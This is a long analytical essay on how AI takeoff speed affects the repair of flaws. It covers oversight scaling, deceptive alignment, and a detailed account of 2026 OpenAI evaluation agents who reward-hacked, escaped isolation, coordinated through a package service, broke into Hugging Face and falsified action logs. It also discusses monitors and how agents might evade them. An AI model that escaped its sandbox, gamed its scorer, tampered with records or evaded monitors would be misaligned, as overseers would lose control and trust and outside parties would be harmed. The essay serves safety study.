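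A slower takeoff also changes which flaws are left. Suppose that systems start with ten visible and ten hidden flaws. After six months, an average of 6 visible and 9.5 hidden flaws remain. After four years, 0.2 visible and 6.6 hidden flaws remain on average. By then developers would have fixed nearly every problem they had seen and could easily conclude that their systems were safe.

A flaw's chance of surviving the takeoff depends on how many cycles the takeoff contains, not how many months it lasts. If AI tools shortened the cycle to one month, a six-month takeoff would contain six cycles, and the visible flaw would survive only about 5% of the time. But tools can't always help people notice faults sooner, since some faults appear only in a heat wave or a financial crisis.

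### Where the model is too hopeful

The basic model assumes that the flaw exists from the start, that a repair removes it, and that every cycle offers a fresh chance of finding it. Relaxing any of these assumptions makes a four-year takeoff look much less safe. The table shows the chance that the visible flaw remains.

| Assumption | Six-month takeoff | Four-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 60% | 2% |
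| The flaw appears no earlier than a year before the end | 60% | 36% |
| One repair in four only hides the flaw | 70% | 20% |
| Half of such flaws lie in a blind spot | 60% | 50% |

New flaws can appear at each level of capability, and those that appear last get the fewest cycles. A flaw that first appears a year before the takeoff ends gets two cycles, however long the takeoff has already lasted.

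Some patches remove a symptom but leave its cause in place. The third row assumes that people catch the flaw as often as before, but a quarter of their repairs turn it into a hidden flaw, which they then catch with probability 0.05.

In the last row, the tests cover only half of the flaws, and people catch each of those with probability 0.8. The average success rate in the first cycle is still 0.4. After that, nearly all the remaining flaws are ones the tests don't cover, so further cycles barely help.

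If thousands of copies of a system share a flaw, one unusual event can trigger it in all of them, and the first accident people see may be irreversible.

The model also treats all months alike. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. Progress accelerates because AI helps with AI research, so systems take about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only 3 to cover the rest. In Gan's calibration, three quarters of the danger falls in those last 3 months, a period half as long as one repair cycle. In a takeoff of this shape, extra time near the end is worth much more than extra time at the beginning.

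### Specification failures

A faster takeoff leaves less time to correct a bad objective, and it can skip the stage at which the objective does only minor harm. The cleaning robot did some useful work until it learned to cover its own camera. If robots improve slowly, developers will probably see a few that cover the lens clumsily or only occasionally. If robots improve a great deal within one repair cycle, the first sign of trouble may be a whole fleet that covers its cameras and cleans nothing.

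Extra time helps less if the objective rewards looking good. When a factory reports revenue that doesn't exist and its auditors confirm it, every measure people check looks excellent, so p is low and more cycles help little. Many specification failures start out visible and become hidden as people patch them, because each patch penalises the version of the behaviour people noticed.

### Robustness failures

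Here a faster takeoff increases the danger by making the distributional shift larger. Developers always test a system in conditions older than the ones it will work in. If the gap is six months and AI activity doubles every year, the system will encounter about 1.4 times as much of it as there was during testing. If activity doubles every month, the system will encounter 64 times as much. A trading program tested among human traders could end up trading almost entirely with other programs. Reweighting the old data would help little because it would contain few if any examples of such trading, just as the cleaning robot's training data contained no carpets.

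In a slow takeoff, the shift is smaller at any one time, but more rare events occur because the takeoff lasts longer. A heat wave that comes once in ten years has about a 5% chance of arriving within six months and a 34% chance within four years. People in a slower takeoff are therefore more likely to suffer an accident caused by extreme heat, but also more likely to learn from it while the systems involved are still fairly weak. On balance, a slower takeoff helps most clearly with robustness failures, because they are usually visible and new data usually fix them.

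### Oversight during training

People and trusted AI systems have to judge the behaviour of systems more capable than themselves, and this becomes harder as the difference grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect with games between language models. One model, the "Houdini", tries to get past the oversight, and another, the "Guard", tries to stop it. The researchers rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

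chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system were 400 points above the trusted one in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
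| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for larger gaps. They come from role-playing and small puzzles, so they are better evidence of the trend than of the odds of controlling a real system.

A gradual takeoff can narrow the gap because it produces systems of intermediate ability. A trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, but every check has to succeed. Suppose that the gap is 500 points, and that a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. By the formula, checking the strongest system directly succeeds 15% of the time. With one intermediate system, each of the two checks succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. With two intermediate systems, each check succeeds 55% of the time, but all three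 succeed only 16% of the time. The intermediate systems that a slow takeoff provides are therefore useful, but in this example oversight still fails more than 80% of the time.

A sudden jump in capability produces no intermediate systems to build on. A fast but smooth takeoff still produces them, but developers have to stop and check each one before relying on it, and a company racing its competitors may not want to stop.

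Slowing progress also doesn't guarantee that oversight keeps up. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives an example in which people move more and more AI labour from capability research to oversight research, just enough to prevent runaway growth. Capability then grows exponentially, but each advance in oversight is harder than the last. Oversight eventually grows only roughly as the square root of capability, so it rises about tenfold for each hundredfold rise in capability. The example depends on how quickly oversight research gets harder, which nobody has measured well. According to the paper, the ratio of oversight to capability is also only an assumed measure of safety.

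### Oversight in operation

Takeoff speed affects how well operators are prepared for a failure, but not how long they have to respond once a machine goes wrong. In a fast takeoff, companies have little time to train staff, install monitors and write emergency procedures, and regulators have even less time to prepare.

A slow takeoff gives people that time, but also time to become complacent, like the Tesla driver in Florida and the fictional ambulance dispatchers in New York. People check an unfamiliar machine carefully, but hardly anyone checks a calculator's arithmetic by hand. If AI improves over decades, people may come to trust it like a calculator well before it deserves that trust. Assurance is therefore the class for which it is least clear whether a slower takeoff raises or lowers the danger.

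### Inner misalignment

Extra time helps more if the wrong goal shows in the system's behaviour. An agent that runs past the coin reveals its goal as soon as somebody moves the coin, so its failure resembles the visible flaw in the model. A deceptively aligned system behaves well in tests because it has worked out which behaviour is rewarded, so people would have little chance of catching it even if they repeated the same tests for years.

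Time is more valuable if people use it to improve their methods. Suppose the chance of catching the hidden flaw starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.05 each cycle, reaching 0.40 in the eighth. The probability that the flaw survives all four years is then 12%, compared with 66% if the chance of catching it stays at 0.05. For hidden flaws, much of the benefit of a slow takeoff therefore comes from research into detection, and a slow takeoff without that research is only a little safer than a fast one.

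That research would be easier if gradual progress produced the clumsy early deceivers that Adamczewski expects.

### The number of interacting systems

In a slow takeoff, several companies usually have systems of similar ability, and those systems have to interact. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Developers can test each system alone and still miss a failure that arises only when two of them interact. Competition also gives each company a reason to release its system before testing those combinations.

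A fast takeoff might avoid this by leaving one system far ahead, though everyone would then depend on that system's goal. But in a sudden takeoff like the one in the flash economy story, people face a large number of interactions with almost no time to study them.

### Danger per month and danger per step

So far a longer takeoff has mostly meant more chances for repair. It also means more months of living with systems that might fail. Gan separates these effects by dividing the danger into two parts. State hazard comes from having a system of a certain ability in use, so it accumulates every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, so it accumulates with each gain in ability. Knowledge from safety research reduces both:

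danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Halving the speed halves the monthly step hazard but doubles the number of months, so by itself it leaves the total step hazard unchanged and doubles the total state hazard. Slowing down therefore reduces the total danger only if people learn enough in the extra time. In Gan's calibration they do, because a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. The probability of catastrophe there is 75% for a full-speed takeoff of 18 months and 4.1% if the companies share a rule that stretches the takeoff to 69 months.

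Gan calls these numbers illustrative, and the 75% is the top of the range the paper considers. The calibration also assumes that people learn as much from a month of safety research at the start of the takeoff as at the end. If people learn about dangerous systems mainly by studying them, they will learn less in the early months than the calibration assumes.

### How speed leads to misalignment

A group of researchers has mapped the debate about catastrophic AI risk as a network of hypotheses, each making others more or less likely. In the map, a misaligned human-level system results if people neither align it beforehand nor correct it afterwards. Takeoff speed mainly affects whether they can correct it. They are less likely to succeed if the system resists changes, hides its misbehaviour, or becomes more capable quickly while they look for the problem. Safety methods that aim to align the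 system before it exists depend much less on what happens later.

Speed also affects what a misaligned system can do. In the map, faster economic growth widens the lead of whichever project is ahead, which makes it easier for that project to overpower everyone else. If no project gets that far ahead, faster growth makes society depend on AI sooner, and people who depend on a system can't simply switch it off.

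The researchers say that their logic is more all-or-nothing than the evidence justifies, and that the map leaves out the possibility of recovering after a temporary loss of control. They also find it hard to estimate how much any particular line of safety research would help. The map is therefore better at showing where takeoff speed enters the argument than how much it matters.

### Do small accidents teach people enough?

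The optimistic view is that systems will fail in minor ways before they fail catastrophically, and that people will learn from the minor failures. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a version of this argument that uses fairness as its example, where somebody noticed that AI systems treated groups of people unfairly and a great deal of research followed. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) calls it "correction" when people notice a system gaining power in unintended ways and stop it. Some correction may be easy, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down.

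One reply is that even a slow takeoff may not leave enough time to fix such failures. The survey points out that it could last ten or twenty years, which is short for a technology that affects many parts of society at once. Fairness research, for example, has gone on for years without making AI systems reliably fair.

The period in which people can learn the right lesson from accidents could be even shorter. Weak systems have accidents that look like ordinary product faults, such as a self-driving car misreading a junction, and few people take these as evidence about superintelligence. Very capable systems with bad goals might avoid small accidents and wait to act until they could succeed. Only systems between those extremes would fail in ways that were both alarming and harmless enough to learn from, and nobody knows how long AI would stay at that level.

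People may also recognise a danger and carry on. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments were discussing it at the highest levels by the late 1960s, yet emissions continue, partly because those who profit from them suffer little of the harm. A flawed AI system can make money for years before the flaw does any damage, whereas the harm from a nuclear weapon is immediate and easy to trace. This difference weakens the comparison optimists prefer, with nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945.

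Gan's model shows how competition could produce this result even among companies that understand the danger. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the risk its speed creates. If one company slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit.

Another objection is that successful patches can make the eventual failure worse. The researchers who compared the seven takeover stories concluded that the most dangerous case is one where people can correct weaker misaligned systems one fault at a time, but can't do the same for stronger ones. Each success encourages people to hand over more decisions, until they rely on a system that they can no longer correct. If patches always worked, there would be no catastrophe, and if they never worked, a series of unfixable accidents might persuade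 people to stop. The same problem arises in the repair model when it counts a patch that hides a flaw as a success.

These replies show that a small accident can help, but only if people trace it to its cause, apply the lesson to more capable systems and accept the delay. A slow takeoff provides time for those steps but doesn't ensure that anyone takes them.

### Dangers of a slow takeoff

If the first very capable systems have the right goals, there is nothing to repair and delay has less value. Sarma (2017) concludes in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a fast takeoff would then be less disruptive than a slow one. Takeoff speed describes how quickly the systems become more intelligent, not how quickly people's lives change, and well-designed systems could manage the change with care. The argument is valid, but people are unsure whether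 the first systems will have the right goals. Sarma accepts that a slow takeoff may let people step in if those systems have serious design flaws.

A gradual takeoff can also add up to as much risk as a sudden one. Fifty small advances, each with a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, together have about a 39% chance. Smaller steps are safer only if people examine each one, and an unremarkable advance attracts less scrutiny than a frightening one. Physicists checked whether the first nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere because the test had a clear threshold, which a long series of slightly better AI models lacks.

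A slow takeoff also creates dangers because it lasts longer. More companies and countries have time to build powerful systems, so more of them can make a mistake, and even a benevolent system might not prevent somebody else from building a dangerous one. Automation could put many people out of work while AI is still below human level, and the resulting unrest could weaken the governments that are supposed to regulate it. Laws and institutions designed for today's AI may be out of date by the time they are needed most.

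Most of this shows that a slow takeoff can go badly, but not that a fast one would go better. A fast takeoff avoids some of the competition and complacency, but only by giving people fewer chances to correct problems.

### Does slow adoption provide the time?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that people will have time to adapt even if AI capabilities improve very quickly. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products, and they think most harm comes from adoption, which is slow. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to get much productivity out of electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Self-driving cars have been in development for more than two decades, because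 developers could safely expand road testing only a little at a time.

They claim that n in the repair model depends on how fast organisations change. A breakthrough that made AI a hundred times more capable overnight would still leave time for the repair cycles, because hospitals and banks would take years to rely on it.

They also expect flawed systems to fail while the stakes are low. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off long before letting it run a factory. They treat deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and limit the damage with ordinary safeguards such as restricted access and automatic cut-offs.

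This reasoning works best for visible specification and robustness failures. It is weaker for a system that passes the low-stakes tests because it recognises them as tests. A long record of good behaviour is then poor evidence of safety, and the argument depends on whether inspecting the system can reveal problems that don't appear in its behaviour.

Narayanan and Kapoor use one example to explain why people adopt complex models slowly in medicine, but it also shows that hospitals can adopt a model before it has been adequately tested. The company Epic sold hospitals a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had seemed accurate in Epic's tests, partly because the data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

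They argue that markets and regulators usually punish unsafe companies. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the self-driving industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They offer only four or five companies as evidence, which is not much, and they also give a counterexample. Social media companies have faced far less pressure over their recommendation algorithms, because it is hard to prove that an algorithm caused a particular harm. The two industries differ largely in how visible their harms are, so the success of this remedy also depends on whether a flaw is visible or hidden.

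Narayanan and Kapoor say their optimism could fail if competition is unusually intense, if one company controls so many devices that a single error is catastrophic, or if people adopt AI in important tasks too quickly for regulators to respond. They exclude military AI from the analysis. They had seen no rapid adoption in important tasks when they wrote, but companies have since given coding agents access to live databases and cloud services, and some of those agents have deleted data or caused outages.

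*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that its economic and safety arguments are largely separate. The economic argument is that better AI can't by itself remove the obstacles to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment. A reader can therefore accept that AI will change the economy slowly and still doubt that people will keep control of it.

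Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, further limits the argument from slow adoption. They don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they note that an attacker who misuses AI does not have to wait for organisations to reorganise. They are discussing deliberate misuse, but the point seems to extend to accidents with agents, because an agent that gets out of its developer's control during testing can do harm before any customer has adopted it.

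Critics also question whether the past is a good guide. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to start improving itself in a feedback loop within 2 to 10 years, producing systems capable enough to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system can't remove many of those limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside it, in laws, organisations and the time real-world experiments take. Their reply is strong if the system needs people's permission to act, but much weaker if it has learned to act without that permission.

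## Have early accidents given warning and led to repairs?

Optimists about a gradual takeoff expect there to be warning accidents, often called warning shots, that reveal a flaw before it can cause a catastrophe. They also expect people to repair the flaw in time.

An incident in July 2026 tested both predictions. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. No person intended this, so it was an accident in the 2016 sense, although the agents knew they were exceeding their task.

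### From impossible tasks to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each task gives the agent a weakness in a program, which it must use to retrieve hidden data called the "flag". According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off the filters it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal service.

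Some of the tasks were impossible, which neither OpenAI nor the test's creators had intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents that couldn't make progress started looking for other ways to pass, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in the package service, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, together sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research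 model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials, which were already exposed online, and posted them to the board. The next day the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. According to OpenAI, they went from running commands on a single machine to having administrative control in several parts of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

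The attack then lost most of its force, apparently by luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all of the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the breach until 20 July.

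### A check that did not exist

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, which they could have submitted for full marks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, which OpenAI had not set it up to do.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Both are reward hacking, but the motive affects which repair would work. Better protection of the answers would stop an agent that wants to steal them, but not one that already has them and is looking for a way to make them seem honestly earned.

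The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the common project and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part.

This account comes from investigators who spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read them all, so they gave most of the material to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing and described malicious acts too favorably. The investigators noticed no lies, but they aren't confident that they would have. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to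 their conclusions except where they note it.

### Sorting the breach

Every class of failure has some claim to the breach, though none of them covers it.

| Class | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Agents had earned reward for cheating in training | Some agents gave up their own chance of a good score |
| Robustness | The message board was unlike the settings in which the models had learned to cooperate | The agents stayed highly competent |
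| Learned goal | A habit of cooperating through an official tool seems to have spread to unofficial channels | Training had also rewarded the unofficial kind |
| Oversight in operation | Staff saw signs of trouble and let the tests continue | This doesn't explain why the agents attacked anyone |

The evidence is strongest for the specification failure. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found tasks in which cheating had been rewarded. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and got the reward. Both this kind of cheating and probing of the surrounding systems became more common as training went on.

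Goal misgeneralisation describes only part of this behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through a tool made for that purpose, and it believes that they generalised from this to improvised channels. If nothing else in training had encouraged improvising, the feedback would have been correct and the models would have learned too broad a lesson from it, as with the coin at the end of the level. But agents that improvised a channel in training sometimes gained from it, which made the feedback faulty. This part of the behaviour is therefore not goal misgeneralisation as Shah, Varma and colleagues define it.

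Each of these classes describes one system and the people responsible for it, so they leave out much of what happened in July. A single agent with an impossible task would probably have given up or cheated on a small scale. Most of the 700 attackers got the idea for the attack by reading the board, and some received assignments from other agents. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it.

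Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Coordinators looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Reward hacking explains why the group existed and what it was after, but not why these agents risked their own tasks, since an agent that simply maximised its own score would have refused.

Perrow's idea of complex interaction describes this part better. A package service is harmless when one agent uses it, but with thousands of agents it became a meeting place, which none of its designers had planned for. A record of the breach would therefore need to list the interaction among agents as well as the initial fault (training that rewarded cheating) and the missing defence (nobody stopped the tests).

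### Eleven weeks of warnings

The breach had a long prehistory, which OpenAI's report sets out by date.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package service, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there, asking others for a file that it needs |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time a team at OpenAI notices the message board and some forbidden internet access |
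| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. The staff on call trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | The agents' activity overloads the service. Staff discover the intrusion, rebuild the service and close the opening |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw |
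| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |

This case fits the gradual view's forecast about accidents. The agents' behaviour got worse in steps over nearly three months, and each step left visible traces. In May the agents were passing notes, and by the end of June they controlled a server. They also wrote openly about what they were doing, as the clumsy early deceivers in Adamczewski's argument would.

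The forecast about repairs has been less accurate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents either did not know of the message board in early July or did not understand what it meant. The event looked to them like an intrusion into a package service, so they repaired that service.

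That repair lasted less than two days. Staff had quickly and competently closed the route that the agents had used, but the more important flaw was the agents' habit of looking for routes, which the repair didn't change. The research model had been in training during the weeks when the message board and the internet access were available, and its agents rebuilt both after the repair.

### Pauses, safeguards and another escape

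On 20 July OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym evaluations, and five days later it ended all training and use of the research model. It also paused some other work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in mid-August that parts of training had stopped for two weeks and that the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller runs continued. In a statement that month, OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research.

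The new safeguards correspond to different classes of failure. Stricter isolation and fewer network connections limit the damage whatever the cause. Changes to training are meant to address the specification failure by discouraging cheating, and the interaction among agents by teaching models not to trust messages from unverified sources. For oversight, OpenAI now runs automatic monitors that read the models' reasoning during training and evaluation. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

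OpenAI says that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents stated their plans openly in their reasoning. However, the staff on call got an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue. The rule to stop when in doubt may therefore help more than the earlier alarm.

OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, but the effect is much larger than that of instructions on o3 in METR's tests. The finding suggests that customers were safer than the researchers' own network, and that the least protected systems were the ones still under development.

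On 25 September OpenAI disclosed similar failures, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two cases. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data. In the other, they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Neither case seems to have exposed anything private. Because both date from the summer, they may have happened before the repairs, so they are poor evidence that the repairs failed.

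The next case is better evidence. In September, after OpenAI had announced its new protocols, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the pause ended on 1 October, so it began on 20 September. This time the company noticed and contained the escape itself, and no break-in elsewhere was reported. The same kind of failure had recurred within about two months, but it did much less harm.

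Before resuming frontier AI training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents exploited flaws, which OpenAI then fixed, to escape their isolated environments, reach the live internet and communicate. OpenAI says they found no easy way to escape while hiding their activity from its monitors. METR and Redwood Research separately reported weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

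Warning accidents are clearly not scarce. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Other companies have had related trouble, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports that those companies' agents also improvised message boards. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 92 agent failures that involved no attacker, 87 of them with real harm, though a catalogue of public reports can't show how often agents fail.

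### How long did the repair take?

The dates give a rough length for one repair cycle, but that length depends greatly on the starting date chosen and on what counts as the flaw.

| What people repaired | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening in the package service | 5 July, when staff discovered the intrusion | 6 July, when the rebuilt service went online | 1 |
| The same opening | 27 June, the first alert | 6 July | 9 |
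| The wider problem of agents getting out through the service | 26 May, about when a team noticed it | 6 July, when the repair that failed was in place | 41 |
| The security of the research environment | 20 April, the first known sign | 1 October, when training resumed | 164 |

The technical work took about a day once somebody decided it was urgent. Most of the 41 days passed between one group noticing the behaviour and another acting on it. Better procedures could shorten that wait without any progress in alignment, and OpenAI's new rules for alerts are an attempt to do so.

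The 164 days are close to the six months assumed in the repair model, although one case can't confirm the assumption. The figure may also be too low, because there is no date yet for when OpenAI's models stopped looking for ways around its walls and monitors. Resuming training shows only that OpenAI was satisfied with those safeguards.

Nobody outside the company had traced the flaw to its source either. The independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that outsiders examine both. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and that time would also count as part of the repair cycle.

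A repair must also reach everyone who needs it. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. Other people's systems remained exposed for at least six months after the fix was written.

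### Is AI improving faster than people can repair it?

Whether 164 days is slow depends on how much more capable AI becomes in that time. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every six months. It grows by about 3% during a nine-day repair, so the repaired system is practically as capable as the one that failed. During a 164-day repair, it grows 1.9-fold. If the doubling time is three months, it grows 3.5-fold during the longer repair, and a considerably stronger generation of systems is already in use by the time people finish correcting the previous one.

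The doubling time is hard to measure, partly because models cheat, which is the flaw being repaired. METR's highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which counts cheating as success, is about 24 times its lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every six months, that gap equals over two years of progress, so uncertainty about a single model could make a recent trend look flat or very steep.

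Even a precise trend would be weak evidence about takeoff speed. A steady doubling time before AI reaches human level doesn't show what happens afterwards, and scores on coding tasks can't replace world output as the measure in Christiano's test. The people who build an index from many benchmarks also partly choose its scale, so equal steps on it needn't mean equal gains in what AI can do in the world.

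A shortening doubling time would be more interesting, because a feedback loop of AI improving AI would produce one. But companies can also speed up progress by spending more on computing power and staff. To show that acceleration sustains itself, researchers would have to separate AI's contribution from those inputs and show that progress would keep accelerating without further growth in them. A company's report that AI writes most of its code or does much of its research would not be enough, since AI might have done only the easy part, or something else might still limit the pace.

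The same progress can also speed up repairs. Wijk and colleagues say that, despite their assistant's faults, an investigation of this size would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. OpenAI used agents to find holes in its own defences, and it expects models to do most security work soon. If so, defenders and escaping agents would both get faster. But in July, the agents needed less than two days to get round a repair that had taken OpenAI 41 days to make.

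### How much does the breach support a gradual takeoff?

An accident like this one favours the gradual view only a little, because people who expect a sudden jump in the future also accept that today's systems have accidents. Suppose somebody with a gradual view would have given such an accident a 90% chance of happening by 2026, and somebody who expects a jump would have given it 60%. Seeing the accident then multiplies the odds in favour of the gradual view by 1.5, so a reader who started at 50% should move to 60%.

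The breach is stronger evidence about whether people use the warnings they get, and that evidence is mixed. OpenAI overlooked or misread signs for weeks, then stopped profitable work twice, published an unflattering account and caught the next escape earlier. These responses came after a company outside OpenAI had suffered harm and said so publicly. It is hard to tell how much would have changed if the agents had done the same damage only to OpenAI's own servers.

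Nobody knows how many more such warnings there will be. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the breach a major warning shot and said that, in their personal view, it might be the last. Some details of the case support that worry. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. These entries were small, easily spotted tests aimed at the automatic scorer. The investigators could recognise them largely because the agents left their reasoning visible, which more capable agents might not do.

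## How do these classifications direct research?

Amodei and colleagues wrote their 2016 list both to classify accidents and to start research, so they proposed experiments that researchers could run immediately. Research on two of their problems, side effects and scalable oversight, has since developed very differently.

### Side effects, from vases to calendars

To study side effects, Amodei and colleagues proposed testing an agent in a toy room with a simple goal, such as moving a block, and many obstacles, such as vases, that it isn't told to avoid. The goal stays the same but the obstacles change position between episodes, so the agent can't pass by memorising one layout. A penalty for side effects that worked there would then be tested in real environments, and finally on completely new tasks.

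The gridworld with a box in the agent's way was an early, simpler version in which the agent could spoil only one thing. Researchers then looked for better penalties. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna and colleagues penalised an agent for making states unreachable. The agent is therefore penalised for pushing a box into a corner, which permanently rules out many arrangements of the room, but only slightly for a push it can undo.

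Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli generalised the idea in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They give the agent some extra goals that it never has to pursue, and penalise actions that change how well it could pursue them. In simplified form:

reward = task reward − λ × average change in the scores attainable on the extra goals

The change is measured against doing nothing. Suppose one extra goal is to have the vase on the table and another is to have the lamp on, and the robot could score 10 on either. Breaking the vase cuts the first score to 0 and leaves the second at 10, so the average change is 5. If λ is 1, the robot will break the vase only if doing so gains it more than 5 points on its task. The extra goals needn't be things the designers care about. The hope is that an action with large effects on many goals probably has a large effect on the true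 goal too.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent freezes births and deaths in the cells around it, so it can wreck a moving pattern by walking up to it, and the damage can keep spreading long afterwards. Neither penalty was practical in worlds this large. Estimating the attainable scores for many random goals would take too much data, so *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tried the method with a single extra goal.

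A year later, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) described the baseline, the measure of change and the strength of the penalty as still hard to choose. Amodei and colleagues had already noted the difficulty of the first two.

The problem has come back with language-model agents, under another name. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests for "collateral damage", which it defines roughly as follows:

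collateral damage = changes the agent made, minus changes the user authorised

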